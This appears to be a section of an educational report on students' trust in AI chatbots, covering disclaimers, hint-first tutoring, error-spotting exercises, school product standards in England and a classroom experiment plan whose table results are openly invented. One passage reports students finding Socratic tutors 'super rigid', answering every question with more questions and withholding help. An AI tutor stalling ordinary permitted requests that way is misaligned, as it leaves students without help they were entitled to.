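Both sides may be right about different reminders. Most teenagers already know what "You are talking to a machine" tells them, though it could help a five-year-old who thinks a red panda is answering. "This answer may be wrong" is about reliability, and the disclaimer experiment gives it modest support. The English standards suggest a third kind, "Consider asking a classmate or teacher about this", to remind users that AI can't replace human relationships, and it also gives students something to do. An acceptance test with a different reminder for each group would show which reminders, if any,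 lead students to accept fewer wrong answers without accepting fewer right ones.

### What checking to require

A warning leaves students to decide whether to check an answer. Liao and Sundar's verification buttons made checking part of the procedure, and a teacher can do the same by asking for a page number or a result from the three-step source check with each answer. This takes time, and students may learn to copy a page number without reading the page, so one properly checked claim is worth more than ten references.

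Requiring students to make an attempt first is another kind of checking, because it gives them their own answer to compare with the chatbot's. Under the English standards, products should begin with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after a "genuine learner attempt". They should also record when students ask the software to do their thinking for them, and report it to teachers. The results from Turkey and the Socratic tutoring experiment support the general idea of making students try first. The records are a further burden, since teachers have to find time to read them and pupils have to accept being watched.

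Safeguards built into a chatbot do not protect students who give up on it and switch to an ordinary one. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), 20 of 132 programming students (15%) said they had used another chatbot during an experiment with AI teaching assistants. The rate was highest (23%) among students whose assistant asked Socratic questions and had the full context of their problem, though it was not significantly higher than in the other groups. One student called the assistant "super rigid", and another described "circle reasoning", in which it met every question with more questions.

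In ordinary use, many students ignore the hints. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, compared 9,490 chats from benchmarks and real courses. Real students followed the chatbot's step-by-step guidance much less than is assumed in the benchmarks, and often rephrased the question or asked more directly instead. Neagu and colleagues argue that this need not harm learning, because students may have good reasons for it. For example, someone checking a finished solution doesn't need a hint about the first step. A tutor should therefore let students skip the hints once they have made an attempt.

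Teachers who set up their own chatbots may also find that the chatbots don't follow their instructions. Liu and colleagues tested extra software around the model that targets particular failures. In a study with 200 participants playing students, it reduced the average number of these failures per conversation by 65.2%. The largest reductions were in overloading people with information and in asking several questions at once. The study didn't measure learning. A teacher without such software can at least test the chatbot by playing an impatient student before giving it to a class.

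### What to teach

Schools are often advised to explain how AI works. The experiment with three videos was a small controlled test of that advice, and the explanation helped only when the chatbot contradicted itself. A term of lessons might help more than a five-minute video.

Lessons that use a chatbot may have a different effect from lessons about one. *Learner perception changes of ChatGPT over ten days* (Han and Lee, 2025) followed 23 beginners through a Python course in which they programmed with ChatGPT's help. By the end, the learners' trust in ChatGPT and their perception of it as human-like had both increased significantly. Their concern about privacy also rose, so they had not become uncritical in every way.

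The study had no control group, so we can't tell whether the course caused these changes. We also can't tell whether the extra trust was misplaced, since ChatGPT is good at beginners' Python and learners who found this out had reason to trust it more. Still, the result gives schools reason to be cautious about counting hours spent with a chatbot as AI literacy.

Yazan and colleagues found that when their chatbot was wrong, people who were more familiar with chatbots were less likely to reach the correct answer, while people with higher digital literacy were more likely to. These are correlations among adults, but they suggest that skill in finding and judging information protects people from a chatbot's errors in a way that experience with chatbots does not.

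A more direct approach is to have students practise finding errors. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes AlgoGPT, a programming tutor with two modes. In one, the student writes code and the tutor asks questions about it. In the other, the student gives instructions in ordinary language, and the tutor is designed to write code with subtle mistakes or missing logic for the student to review. As with faulty worked examples on paper, students need to know that the code may contain mistakes.

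Practice at finding errors in chatbot answers can also make students too suspicious. Students who see only faulty answers will learn that rejecting everything earns full marks. The exercises should include correct answers, and students should have to say what, if anything, is wrong and how they know.

Teachers don't need to discourage politeness. In *Should Students Be Polite to AI?*, a blog post prompted by the AI company Anthropic's ban on extreme abuse of its models, Ross (2026) argues that teachers can model courtesy and explain its purpose without suggesting that a chatbot has human emotions. This seems sensible, since politeness is a weak sign of whether a student believes a wrong answer. Checking chatbot answers against a textbook would be a better use of class time than removing "please" from prompts.

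### Who makes sure that products comply

A school can't assume that a product on sale meets the official standards. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) suspected in January that many tools in English schools did not yet meet them. The Department for Education said in a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* that it was encouraging companies to comply and considering a consultation on certifying AI products for education. In early November the government was also working on a code of practice for educational technology, according to Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026).

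Certifiers could check that a chatbot tutor has no human name, gives hints before answers and avoids flattery. Teachers would still have to measure whether their own class accepts fewer wrong answers from it.

### A plan for one class

The following plan tests whether practice in checking reduces misplaced trust. It is for an invented class of 30 students, aged about 16, who are studying pendulums and springs. The teacher randomly assigns half the students to a practice group and half to a comparison group.

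1. **Week 1: teach the basics without a chatbot.** Everyone learns the main formulas and where to find them in the textbook.
2. **Week 2: give the first acceptance test.** Each student judges 20 chatbot answers, 12 right and 8 wrong, after writing down an answer of their own. Textbooks stay open. The teacher describes the session as a study of how students work with a chatbot, and corrects every error at the end.
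3. **Weeks 3 to 5: use the chatbot.** Both halves use the same one, with short replies, no praise, and hints until the student has made an attempt. Once a week, the practice half spends 20 minutes on printed chatbot answers. The teacher says that some sheets contain errors and others contain none, and students have to find evidence for each decision. The comparison half spends the same time on correct solutions to the same questions.
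4. **Week 6: give the second acceptance test.** It has new questions of the same kind. To keep one set from being easier, half of each group takes set X first and set Y second, and the others take them the other way round.
5. **Week 8: give the ordinary end-of-topic test.** Nobody has a chatbot. Afterwards, the comparison half gets the checking practice too.

Before the first test, the teacher should write down what would count as failure. The plan has failed if, in the second test, the practice half accepts wrong answers at a rate less than 15 percentage points below the comparison half's, or accepts *right* answers at a rate more than 10 points below the comparison half's.

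The first limit allows for chance. Each half makes 120 decisions about wrong answers, so a gap of about 12 points could arise by luck even if all the decisions were independent. They aren't, because one credulous student makes eight of them. The second limit is meant to catch students who have only become suspicious. The table uses invented results to show two possible outcomes for the practice half.

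| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves, first test | 55% | 90% | 1.16 |
| Comparison half, second test | 50% | 90% | 1.28 |
| Practice half, if the plan works | 30% | 90% | 1.81 |
| Practice half, if it fails | 30% | 70% | 1.05 |

In both outcomes, the practice half catches many more errors than before, so a teacher who counted only caught errors would be pleased with either. In the last row, however, students have become slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a chatbot that is right 98% of the time, for every 100 answers they would reject about 20 more right ones than the comparison half and accept 0.4 fewer wrong ones.

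The end-of-topic test checks for a different failure, in which students get better at judging answers but learn less physics. With 15 students in each half, it would detect only a very large difference, so several teachers would have to pool their results to find a smaller one. Students in the two halves will also talk to each other, which could make the practice look less effective than it was.

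If the plan fails, teachers can check the record of what students opened to see why. Students who rejected right answers without opening the book need practice sets that include more correct answers, and a rule that they must give evidence for every rejection. Students who opened the book and still accepted the wrong answers probably need another lesson on pendulums.
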